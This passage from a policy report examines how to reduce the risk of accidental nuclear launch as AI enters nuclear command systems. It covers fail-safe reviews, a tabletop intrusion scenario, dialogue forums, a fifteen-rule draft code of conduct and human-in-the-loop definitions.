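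A review team would start by listing every function between the sensor and the weapon, and asking what happens if the equipment for each one stops, produces a wrong result or accepts commands from the wrong person. The team would then try to cause these failures. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* recommends penetration tests, searches for known weaknesses, security audits, simulations and exercises in which staff play the intruder. It also recommends backup systems, spare channels for critical alerts and manual procedures. The team needs to test these too, since a backup that shares software with the main system may fail along with it.

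The European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, wrote its framework for governments that use AI and other new technologies in NC3. The framework covers 14 risks, from malfunction and cyberattack to poor training, and each recommendation includes questions for a government to ask itself. One question about malfunction is whether the state repeats its fail-safe reviews as technology and threats change. A question about overreliance is whether any measurable indicators would show that officers rely too much on automated results. Another question is whether staff can recognise the signs of an intrusion.

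States can answer these questions privately, which makes the questions easy to accept but also lets states judge themselves too generously. Many are about "how effectively" or "how comprehensively" a state does something, but the framework doesn't define a satisfactory answer, so a defence ministry could rate itself highly on all of these and change nothing. The questions would be more useful if they came with tests. For example, to find out whether officers rely too much on an AI assistant, a commander could have it give wrong advice in an exercise and count how many officers notice.

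In talks, each government could say which questions it had asked, when it last asked them and which it found hardest, while keeping the answers secret. Other states could not verify this, but they would still learn whether a rival had thought about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

### Glossaries, fault trees and exercises

In 2015, the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in Chinese, English, French and Russian. A similar glossary for NC3 would need to define terms such as "probe", "intrusion", "attack" and "false alert". Its drafters can start by having each side write its own definitions, then compare the translations and record the differences that remain. They could test the definitions by asking officials from each country to classify the same ten incidents from short descriptions.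 If one delegation calls an incident spying and another calls it an attack, the definition needs more work.

A generic fault tree lets engineers look for weak points together while keeping their own figures secret. Suppose the disaster at the top of the diagram, T, is that a leader receives a false but confident warning. This happens if a satellite and a radar both report falsely (S and R), or if the software that merges their data invents an attack (M):

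T = (S and R) or M

Engineers call the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the disaster "minimal cut sets". Here they are {S, R} and {M}. The second set has only one member, so a single fault in the merging software is enough, and anyone can see this from the diagram without knowing any probabilities. Each delegation can then check at home whether its own system has the same weakness.

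The tree also shows what a repair would do. If duty officers can see the original sensor data, a software failure lets the false warning through only if the officers also fail to compare the software's output with that data (O). The formula becomes T = (S and R) or (M and O), so no single fault is sufficient any more. The main limitation of a fault tree is that it includes only failures someone has thought of.

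Tabletop exercises are better suited to finding misunderstandings. Organisers reveal a scenario in stages, teams decide what they would do, and then everyone compares their reasons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price" (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Players' decisions are poor predictions of what a president would do with minutes left, but their reasons are more useful, especially if each team first has to guess what the other will say.

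### An example: a satellite alarm during a network intrusion

In a hypothetical track 1.5 session, two nuclear rivals, A and B, each send a few officials, some retired commanders and several engineers. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

The organisers give the teams a scenario. During a tense week, country A's technicians find malicious code in a commercial ground station that relays satellite data. The satellites serve both conventional forces and missile warning, an example of entanglement. Nobody knows who planted the code. Six hours later, one satellite reports three missiles rising from country B's territory, and A's radars will not be able to confirm or rule out an attack for ten minutes. The teams answer in separate rooms, then compare their answers. They then repeat the exercise with the roles reversed, so that each country has to deal with the uncertainty.

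| Question for both teams | What they can answer | What they keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Who probably planted the code, and why? | Whether they would suspect spying, sabotage or a third party | How they find such code, and whether they plant it themselves |
| Does the intrusion make the alarm more believable or less? | The general rule that officers should follow | Sensor error rates and the threshold for alerting the leader |
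| What could B say within ten minutes that A would believe? | The rank of the caller, the channel and the facts that would help | How quickly each side could launch |
| Which precautions by the other side would look most threatening? | Examples from past alerts, such as bomber crews starting their engines | Current alert plans |

The teams will probably disagree most about whether the intrusion makes the alarm more believable. The intrusion might mean that someone faked the alarm, or that B has been preparing a real attack and wanted to interfere with A's satellites first.

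In the earlier crisis example, the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000, and the sensor detected 99% of real attacks and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert on a day without one. Suppose the chance of a false alert rises to 1 in 20 if the intruder can reach the satellite's data. Suppose also that A's technicians would find such an intrusion either equally often on all days or 25 times as often on days when B attacks. The odds of a real attack are then the original odds multiplied by 1 or 25 for the intrusion, and by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001) for the alarm if the intruder can't reach the data, or about 20 (0.99 ÷ 0.05) if the intruder can.

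| Chance that the attack is real | Intruder could not reach the warning data | Intruder could reach the warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions are equally common on all days | about 50% | about 2% |
| Intrusions are 25 times as common before an attack | about 96% | about 33% |

The same alarm could therefore mean very different things. Well before any crisis, A's engineers can find out which column applies by checking whether someone in the ground station could alter warning data. They do not need B's help to check this, and they should not tell B the result.

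Choosing the row is harder, because it depends on what B's hackers do in ordinary times. B's officials will not admit to spying on ground stations, but they can say that every large state spies on such networks and that they would not read an intrusion as a sign of war themselves. This can shift A's judgement about the row only a little, because A's officials know B would say the same if it were planning an attack. The talks may help more by prompting A's engineers to work out the right column once they return home.

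After the meeting, the organisers write a two- or three-page paper for both governments without naming any speaker. It describes the scenario, the points on which the teams disagreed and a few proposals. For example, it might propose that officers treat data from a compromised station as unconfirmed until a sensor that sends its data by a separate route supports it, or that a state tell its rival when it finds an intrusion in a warning network. Each delegation also writes a confidential memo for its own ministry, with questions for the next fail-safe review. These memos probably matter more than the joint paper, but only if someone with the authority to order a review reads them.

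### The forums compared

Officials from the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have met since 2010 in what diplomats call the P5 process. They meet infrequently and never at the level of heads of state. France chaired their latest session, in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. The governments did not announce it, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) relies on anonymous diplomats for its account. In April, France's foreign minister had listed the year's subjects, which included ways to reduce strategic risks. None of the five governments has said what they discussed in October.

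Public accusations about nuclear testing made those talks harder. On 8 October, at a public event at the UN, the US official Christopher Yeaw repeated an accusation that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, and also accused Russia of past tests. Several diplomatic observers called his presentation confrontational, according to the Arms Control Association. Officials who have just heard such accusations are unlikely to volunteer details about their warning systems.

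Unofficial forums publish more than official talks do. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a glossary of AI terms. Two participants, Melanie Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, have also proposed red lines for military AI. Such meetings include former American and Chinese officials who can still reach people in government.

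The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, studies how states will add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Its CATALINK project is developing a communications system that would keep working in a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis* (September 2026), IST specialists Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an AI crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has worked with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, on how AI affects nuclear risk. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held regional workshops in Europe, East Asia and South Asia in 2018 and 2019 and published three volumes on AI and strategic stability.

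| Forum | Who takes part | Main results | Use by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | Officials from five nuclear states | Nuclear glossary; 2022 leaders' statement on nuclear war | No published measure on false alerts |
| NTI dialogue | American, British and Russian experts | Six proposals on cyber risks | No joint adoption announced |
| Brookings-Tsinghua | American and Chinese experts | AI glossary; proposed red lines | Some overlap with later official statements, but no proven link |
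| IST | Technologists, policymakers and industry | Research on AI in NC3; CATALINK | No known adoption of CATALINK |
| FAS with the Future of Life Institute | More than 60 specialists at the February 2026 meeting | Uses of AI in NC3 sorted by risk | None known |
| SIPRI | Experts from several regions | Three volumes on AI and nuclear risk | None known |

The forum with the most authority has published less about these risks than any other, and it excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most talks focus on the largest powers, even though India and Pakistan would have the least time to check whether an alert was false. SIPRI's South Asian workshop is a rare exception.

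Specialists meeting in Washington can rank the uses of AI by how dangerous they seem, but they cannot show how a Russian or Chinese officer would interpret a particular intrusion. The Brookings-Tsinghua and NTI formats are better for that because people from the rival states answer each other directly. These formats would be better still if they included some serving officers who had worked in a warning centre.

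### The official talks at the end of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation included people from the science, industry and planning ministries, and the Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists no one from either country's defence ministry. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions.

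The current US-China AI Dialogue began in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade talks. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit that month.

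Bessent wanted the two governments to agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", and gave uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and cyberattacks as examples (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). This is joint risk identification, though his examples did not include nuclear warning. For the November round, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Both kinds of method could be useful to a nuclear command that buys AI. But finance and trade officials cannot say how a missile-warning centre would treat an alarm, so the dialogue would need military participants to deal with the example above.

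The two governments set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Neither side appears to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it covered.

Trump and Xi also discussed AI in person when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI,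 but no written statement from the meeting includes this.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin addressed nuclear risk separately, in the declaration they issued in Shenzhen the same day. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but set no date. Press accounts of the text mention no clause on AI. Putin said at a news conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

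The official AI talks mostly leave out nuclear systems, and AI has not been announced as a topic for the promised nuclear talks, so someone would have to bring the two subjects together. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests that China, Russia and the United States begin with pre-launch notification, which would tell warning officers about missile tests in advance. A working group on notification could also discuss false alerts in general, because its members would already include people who understand missile warning. ECFR expects the talks to stall over who is responsible for nuclear risk. China has long held that the other two must act first because their arsenals are much larger.

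### Whether talks produce anything but words

Sceptics can point to the 1985 declaration by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Joe Biden and Putin repeated it in June 2021, as did the leaders of the five recognised nuclear states on 3 January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and in November the leaders repeated the declaration in Shenzhen.

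Official talks also stop easily, and the reason may have nothing to do with their subject. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, when the American side asked for more openness about China's arsenal. They made little reported progress, and China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to ECFR.

Some ideas from outside government have become policy. In 2016 NTI convened a study group that urged every nuclear state to reduce cyber risks on its own, and NTI later campaigned for an American fail-safe review. Congress required the review in a law for fiscal 2022. This account comes from NTI, which has an interest in taking credit, and Congress may have had other reasons. But NTI had asked for the review in public and in private, and its co-chair Sam Nunn had once led the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the idea at least reached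 people who could order the review.

In the early 1980s, Nunn had also worked with Senator John Warner and outside experts on a proposal for centres where Americans and Soviets would jointly manage nuclear crises. The two governments agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but these required less trust because each side staffed its own and used it mainly to exchange notifications.

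The NTI dialogue with Russian experts has had less success so far. Its six proposals include a promise not to interfere with nuclear systems and an end to policies that threaten nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack. NTI published them in September 2023, a year and a half into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Neither government has announced that it accepts the proposals that depend on both of them. The participants had recognised that outsiders might be unable to verify such promises, which makes it hard to persuade a suspicious defence ministry to accept them even when relations are better.

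These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an unofficial idea has better prospects if one government can carry it out alone, without revealing secrets or waiting for a rival. China's behaviour on missile tests fits this pattern. It has rejected calls for new notification agreements, but ECFR notes that it voluntarily told the United States and others about tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

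As an equally modest first step in the dialogue promised in Shenzhen, each of the three governments could carry out its own fail-safe review and tell the others when it had finished, which method it had used and when it would repeat the review. The others could not check the quality of the work, but the reviews could continue even if one government suspended the dialogue over Taiwan or Ukraine.

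## A draft code of conduct and its fifteen rules

To go further than separate national reviews, governments would need a common text to negotiate over. Emily Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, wrote the fullest public draft. She published it in the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* in 2025, and the Nautilus Institute, which funded the research, released an updated version in March 2026. In the University of Sydney's *Global code urged to prevent nuclear launch errors amid AI threats* (2025), she said the code was meant to prevent crises, not to achieve disarmament.

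Crawford states each rule in one sentence and adds a commentary on how to apply it. Rules 1 to 6 restate duties that states already have under international law. Rules 7 to 15 recommend practices, most of which she takes from what nuclear-armed states are known to do.

| Rule | What it asks of states |
|---|---|
| 1 | Do not threaten or use nuclear force in breach of the UN Charter |
| 2 | Obey the law of armed conflict and other treaties, including those on nuclear-weapon-free zones |
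| 3 | Distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate and avoid indiscriminate attacks |
| 4 | Train nuclear personnel in the law of armed conflict |
| 5 | Teach operators that they must refuse manifestly illegal launch orders |
| 6 | Respect the neutrality of states outside the war |
| 7 | Set up an accountable command authority and require two people for every launch decision and step |
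| 8 | Keep nuclear weapons away from the high command post and early-warning sites |
| 9 | Give NC3 communications their own systems, separate from those of conventional forces |
| 10 | Set up a secure hotline with other nuclear-armed states |
| 11 | Do not attack a nuclear state's high command or interfere with its surveillance satellites and similar sensors |
| 12 | Do not take reprisals or countermeasures against NC3 |
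| 13 | Do not share or spread technology that is essential to NC3 |
| 14 | Keep humans in the decision chain and never leave a launch decision to AI |
| 15 | Create a body to monitor compliance |

### The legal rules

Rules 2, 3 and 6 mostly concern how a state would fight a nuclear war, so they have little to do with launches by mistake. Rule 1 is relevant to them. In her commentary, Crawford asks each state to write down what it counts as an armed attack, whether it believes it may use force against an imminent attack, and what "imminent" means. A state that launches on warning claims self-defence before anything has landed, so its answers would show how much evidence it thinks it needs before launching. But Crawford allows states to keep these documents classified, which would hide the answers from rivals.

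Rules 4 and 5 depend on the people who receive a launch order. International criminal law obliges them to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. This duty might stop a leader who ordered the destruction of a city without provocation. It would rarely stop a mistaken launch, because an order to retaliate against an apparent attack would not look unlawful to a missile crew, and the short message they receive contains no evidence about the attack.

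Crawford also wants legal advisers to take part at every stage of the decision. A lawyer who joined the emergency conference would see the same false sensor data as everyone else and have only minutes to comment on it. Lawyers could do more in peacetime by reviewing the prepared strike options and removing unlawful ones before a president has to choose among them.

The law of state responsibility is more useful against accidents. A state is responsible for what its forces do even when they disobey instructions, so it could not deny responsibility for a launch by a rogue crew. Crawford also argues that states must take reasonable steps to minimise the risk of an accidental launch, and that this duty of care might require a state to warn others of a strike it had launched inadvertently. None of her fifteen rules requires such a warning, although few clauses would fit the code's purpose better.

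### Two people for every launch

Rule 7 covers both carrying out an order and deciding to give one. Crawford writes that most nuclear-armed states already seem to follow practices such as a two-person rule. Far fewer require two people to agree on the decision itself. Her commentary also asks that at least two authorised people agree to any launch, "whether in attack or defence". She is mainly concerned about a leader or officer with launch authority using it illegally.

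States could easily confuse the two requirements. In SBS's *New Australian call for global nuclear launch rules to avoid 'devastating' accident*, Crawford gives France as an example of a country using the two-person rule. But the French president decides alone. The head of the president's military office only authenticates the order, which means confirming who gave it without judging whether it is right. If authentication were enough, the United States would also comply, and Rule 7 would change very little.

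If the rule means that two people must agree, Israel's practice probably comes closest. Pakistan's command authority can decide by majority, and China's commission is formally collective. France and the United States would have to change their systems. Britain would too, because each prime minister writes the letters of last resort alone. India would have to decide whether its Political Council can overrule the prime minister. Russia might already comply if the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff can refuse consent, but outsiders do not know whether either can. North Korea would have to give up one-man control.

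Russia's Perimetr system shows how much depends on the wording of the rules. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet version would pass launch authority to a lower-level official if contact with the leadership failed. This keeps a human in the chain, as Rule 14 requires. It would break Rule 7 if that official could act alone, but Crawford's commentary accepts "delegated" people, so adding a second junior officer might be enough to comply. Two junior officers could then decide whether to launch, although the rule was meant to make that decision more accountable.

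The conflict is sharpest in the United States, because the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, so opponents would argue that Congress cannot give a subordinate the power to block an order. A president could accept the rule voluntarily, but could also withdraw it during a crisis. The vice-president would be a more independent second person than the defense secretary, because a president can dismiss a defense secretary who disagrees but cannot dismiss the vice-president.

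A second person reduces the risk of a mistaken launch only if they judge the evidence independently. Suppose a leader would order a launch after one in ten convincing false alerts. If a second official made the same mistake equally often but independently, both would agree to launch after only one in a hundred. If that official deferred to the leader 80% of the time and judged independently otherwise, the figure would be 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about one in twelve, so the rule would achieve very little. These numbers are invented, but the two judgments are unlikely to be fully independent, because military subordinates learn to defer and both people would probably be looking at the same screen.

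The drawback is that a state might fail to retaliate when it wants to. If an aide has a 90% chance of reaching each of the two people in time, the chance of reaching both is only 81%. Having three deputies for the second person raises that to almost 90%, but only if a single attack or communications failure can't cut off all of them. An enemy planning a surprise attack would try to cut them all off.

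A narrower rule would avoid most of this drawback. It could require two people to agree to any launch before a nuclear weapon has exploded, and allow one person to decide afterwards. This would cover first use and launch on warning, where the danger of a mistake is greatest, without letting an enemy prevent retaliation by killing one of the two officials in a nuclear attack. It would still require the American president to share authority, so the United States would probably reject it for now.

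### Weapons, command posts and warning sites

Rule 8 deals with a danger that arises mainly in wartime. Crawford expects an enemy to attack nuclear weapons early in a nuclear conflict. If the weapons are next to a command post or a warning radar, the same strike also destroys the state's ability to detect further attacks or confirm that none are coming. Officers might take the sudden loss of a radar for the start of a larger attack and recommend a launch. Conventional wars carry the same danger. Kimball notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

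The rule does not protect against a false alert in peacetime. It also does not stop an intruder from moving between two sites a thousand kilometres apart if they share a network. A modern version would need to require separate networks as well as separate locations.

Crawford does not name any state that would have to move its weapons, and secrecy about command posts makes it hard for outsiders to tell which would. The United States, Russia and China have plenty of room to keep these sites apart, but Israel and North Korea have much less. Mobile launchers make compliance harder for any state, because a launcher that hides by moving may pass close to a radar. The rule also sets no minimum distance, so two halves of the same base might count as separate even though one nuclear warhead would destroy both. A better test would be whether the command post could still work after a nuclear strike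 on the weapons.

Moving these sites is expensive, and longer communication lines give an enemy more places to cut them. Separation can also make attacking the command post more tempting, because an enemy can destroy it without hitting the weapons, perhaps hoping to prevent a launch order. Rule 8 therefore works best with Rules 11 and 12, which protect command systems from attack. On its own, it is probably the least urgent of the practical rules for preventing accidents.

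### Keeping NC3 technology to oneself

Rule 13 is meant to prevent intruders from learning how a command system works by studying a copy of it elsewhere. In the commentary, Crawford asks states to keep the software and hardware unique to their NC3 out of their own non-nuclear systems and other countries' NC3. With fewer copies in use, intruders would have fewer chances to steal one and search it for flaws. The rule would also prevent the same flaw from affecting several countries at once.

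The United States would have to change its plans to follow rules 9 and 13, which separate nuclear from conventional communications and technology, respectively. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) lists the Pentagon's intention to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems among the main dangers. An enemy attack on the conventional side of a shared system might seem to threaten the nuclear side. Kimball also warns that staff could misconfigure software meant mainly for conventional forces and accidentally set off a nuclear weapon.

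Rule 13 is harder to apply to alliances. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye have aircraft that could deliver American nuclear bombs in a war, and according to Crawford each maintains its own NC3 system for this purpose. A strict reading of the rule would forbid the United States to supply the equipment their crews need to receive and authenticate orders within the alliance. It would also raise questions about NORAD, which the United States runs jointly with Canada, and about the warning radar in England. The rule does allow sharing that is "strictly required", but every government would claim that its own arrangements meet that standard.

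Rule 13 also conflicts with two of the draft's other aims. Rule 10 recommends an open-source hotline that all nuclear-armed states would use, which means sharing communications technology with rivals. If one state developed a better lock for its weapons, Rule 13 would discourage it from helping another state install the same lock, even though doing so would make everyone safer. Exempting hotlines and safety devices would fix both problems.

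The largest gap in the code is commercial products. The commentary covers only technology unique to NC3, which excludes any AI model or processor that thousands of companies also use. Attackers can study these components most easily. Banning them would force each state to develop its own versions, at great expense and with fewer people to find the mistakes. Requiring states to list commercial components and test them separately would cost less and uncover more mistakes.

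### Failures that the rules leave uncovered

| Failure | Rules that help | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A technical fault or slip fires a weapon | 7, through two-person steps | No equipment tests; no duty to warn the country in the missile's path |
| A crew or official launches without authority | 5 and 7 | No requirement for electronic locks |
| A leader orders a launch because of a false alert | 7 and 14 | Both people may trust the same false data |
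| AI reports an attack that is not happening | 14, after the error has occurred | No rules on testing, labelling or independent sensors |
| A state launches on warning | 1, if the state defines "imminent" | No limit on the practice |
| An intruder enters a command network | 9, 12 and 13 | No duty to tell a rival about an incident |
| A software update introduces a fault | None | No review before or after installation |
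| War cuts communications | 8 to 12 | No guidance on what officers should assume when a link fails |

Rule 14 bars AI from the launch decision but not from handling the information that leads to it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles, and AI could change how they process, verify and present data. Crawford uses the Petrov incident to argue for keeping a human in the chain. But Petrov had reasons to doubt his computer, and a future officer might see no such reasons if a program had already merged and explained all the evidence.

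The draft does not restrict launch on warning. The commentary on Rule 12 comes closest, where Crawford argues against interfering with NC3 because leaders need enough time to assess what is happening. States that followed this argument would avoid shortening their rivals' time to decide, but they could still plan to fire their own weapons within minutes of a warning.

The draft code also doesn't require states to give notice of cyber incidents. Rule 10 would give them a hotline, but they would not have to use it when a network fails or a hacking operation goes wrong. In September 2026, American officials made the more specific proposal that Washington and Beijing notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the resulting arrangements include no means of enforcement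 or verification.

No rule requires states to review their software. The body proposed in Rule 15 would monitor whether states follow the code, but the code contains no technical standards for it to check. This omission matters more as AI spreads. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

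Even thorough reviews would have limits. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can reproduce the whole of NC3 during a real crisis. He considers exercises essential but insufficient. A state that passed every test could therefore still discover a new failure during a crisis, which is an argument for keeping AI out of some functions altogether.

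SBS quotes Crawford as listing a commitment to "no first strike" among the contents of the code, meaning that a state would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. But the draft contains no such pledge, and Rule 1 forbids only the unlawful use of nuclear force. China and India already have no-first-use policies, but adding a pledge would make the code much harder for the other nuclear-armed states to accept. It would also do little to prevent a mistaken launch, because a leader who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way thinks the other side has already struck first.

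### Three other lists

The European Leadership Network's self-assessment framework contains rules that Crawford's draft lacks. The network wants humans to oversee the choice of nuclear targets. It asks states to announce close approaches to other countries' satellites and to stop destroying satellites with ground-launched missiles, because the debris could damage early-warning satellites. It also wants governments to digitally sign the images, video and audio they exchange, so that a leader could tell a real message from a deepfake.

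The Rome Declaration of July 2026 covers far more. According to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), more than 200 people took part in the conference that produced it, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The conference followed a smaller meeting in Chicago, where about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts drew up the declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025). None of the participants could make commitments on behalf of a government.

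The Rome declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also calls on nuclear states to conduct fail-safe reviews, prevent cyber operations against NC3, lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning. Other parts concern the general pace of AI development and the elimination of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not define "reckless", and every government would describe its own use of AI as careful.

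Nikita Gryazin responded in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that a treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time, and that states could start with voluntary measures, such as telling each other about exercises that involve autonomous systems. He also proposed a minimum standard for AI in warning, under which decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This standard would fill the gap in Rule 14 better than anything in the declaration.

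Kimball proposed the Arms Control Association's steps at the same conference and repeated them in September. He wants states to keep human control over nuclear use, give up plans for prompt retaliation and declare that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices.

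Kimball's most specific proposal is automated "firebreaks", which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approves it. For example, he suggests physically disconnecting the AI that helps with early warning from the authority to launch. The AI could display a warning on a screen, but no cable would carry its output to the launch system, and a person would have to give any order through separate equipment. He would also keep AI out of choosing targets, both in war plans and during a nuclear war.

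This kind of firebreak protects well against software that sends a firing command because of a fault or an intrusion, but it can't stop a person from believing what is on the screen and giving the order. Engineers would also have to choose whether an automated block stops everything or lets everything through when it fails. If it stops everything, an intruder could disable a country's deterrent by breaking the block, while if it lets everything through, it protects nobody. Military commands would be tempted to choose the second option. Physical separation avoids part of this problem because it has no software to break. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on a menu of such options, according to the network's *Firebreaks*.

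| Proposed content | Crawford | European Leadership Network | Rome Declaration | Arms Control Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two people must agree | Yes | No | No | No |
| No attacks on NC3 | Yes | Yes | Cyber operations only | No |
| Crisis communications | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews or audits of systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
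| Less reliance on launch on warning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on AI in targeting | No | Human oversight | No | No AI selection |
| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Yes | No | No | Warns of the danger only |
| Nuclear arms reductions | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Human control over nuclear use is the only item that all four lists share. American and Chinese experts have also proposed human control, but they interpret it differently. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang Tianjiao wants a ban on autonomous attacks and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different degrees of automation. Both proposals would still allow a person to order an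 attack that Crawford's draft would prohibit.

The agreement on human control is encouraging, but this is the easiest part of the problem for states, because none of them, except possibly North Korea, wants to hand the launch decision to a machine. The lists differ on measures that would require concessions from states, such as sharing a president's authority, opening software to auditors or giving up the option to fire on warning. The Rome participants and Kimball would also combine accident prevention with disarmament, while Crawford keeps them separate, which probably makes her draft easier for nuclear-armed governments to accept.

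### The smallest set of clauses against accidental launch

A code aimed only at accidental launch, in which no authority has decided to fire, could be much shorter than any of these lists. It would not need to settle who may order a launch, when a state may retaliate or which targets are lawful. Four clauses would cover most of the danger:

1. No computer program can complete all the steps that arm and fire a nuclear weapon. At least one step requires two people to act separately, using equipment that the program cannot control.
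2. The state tests every change to arming and firing equipment on a system with no connection to live weapons, and repeats a full fail-safe review at fixed intervals.
3. Crews physically disconnect the firing circuits of nuclear-capable missiles during transport, maintenance and training.
4. If such a missile is launched by accident, the state immediately warns every country it could reach, and gives the launch site, the expected path and the type of warhead.

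The first clause combines the less controversial half of Rule 7 with a firebreak, and the second covers the reviews that Crawford leaves out. The third responds to the Indian air force's account that connectors stayed attached before the BrahMos accident. It applies to all "nuclear-capable" missiles because radar cannot show whether a warhead is nuclear. The fourth turns Crawford's suggested duty to warn into a rule. India took two days to explain the BrahMos launch publicly.

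These clauses would leave the American president's sole authority untouched, and no state would have to reveal its software. North Korea might object to the first of them if its law on automatic strikes means that no person has to act. Clause 3 would make some missiles unavailable for a few hours or days, which would matter little to a state with others on alert but more to a state with only a few.

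The fourth clause is the hardest to trust, because a state planning an attack could call to report a false accident and gain several minutes. But a surprise attack meant to destroy another country's nuclear forces would need many missiles, and the country receiving the call could count them. If its radar showed a single missile on the announced path, waiting for it to land would usually be much safer than firing back.

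## Keeping nuclear decisions under human control

Under Rule 14 of Crawford's draft, states would keep humans in the decision chain and never leave a launch decision to AI. This rule has more support from nuclear-armed governments than any other proposed rule, and seven of the nine have said something in its favour. But their statements cover different parts of the chain, and several omit the stage where a mistaken launch would begin.

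### In the loop, on the loop and fully automated

A system with a human "in the loop" cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. A fully automated system has no human role. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the American definition of "in the loop" to 2012, when the Defense Department applied it to weapons whose operators must select and authorise specific targets.

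That definition needs adapting for missile warning, where there is no target to select. Suppose a program classifies satellite data as showing missiles rising from a rival's territory. With a human in the loop, the alert reaches senior commanders only after a duty officer approves it. With a human on the loop, it might go out after 30 seconds unless the officer stops it, and under full automation it goes out at once. The first two arrangements differ most when the officer is unsure, because hesitating holds the alert back in the first but lets it through in the second.

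A state can use all three arrangements in the same chain. It might merge sensor data automatically, give officers a veto over alerts and require the president to order any launch. Its government could then say that it keeps a human in the loop, although this would be true only of the last step.

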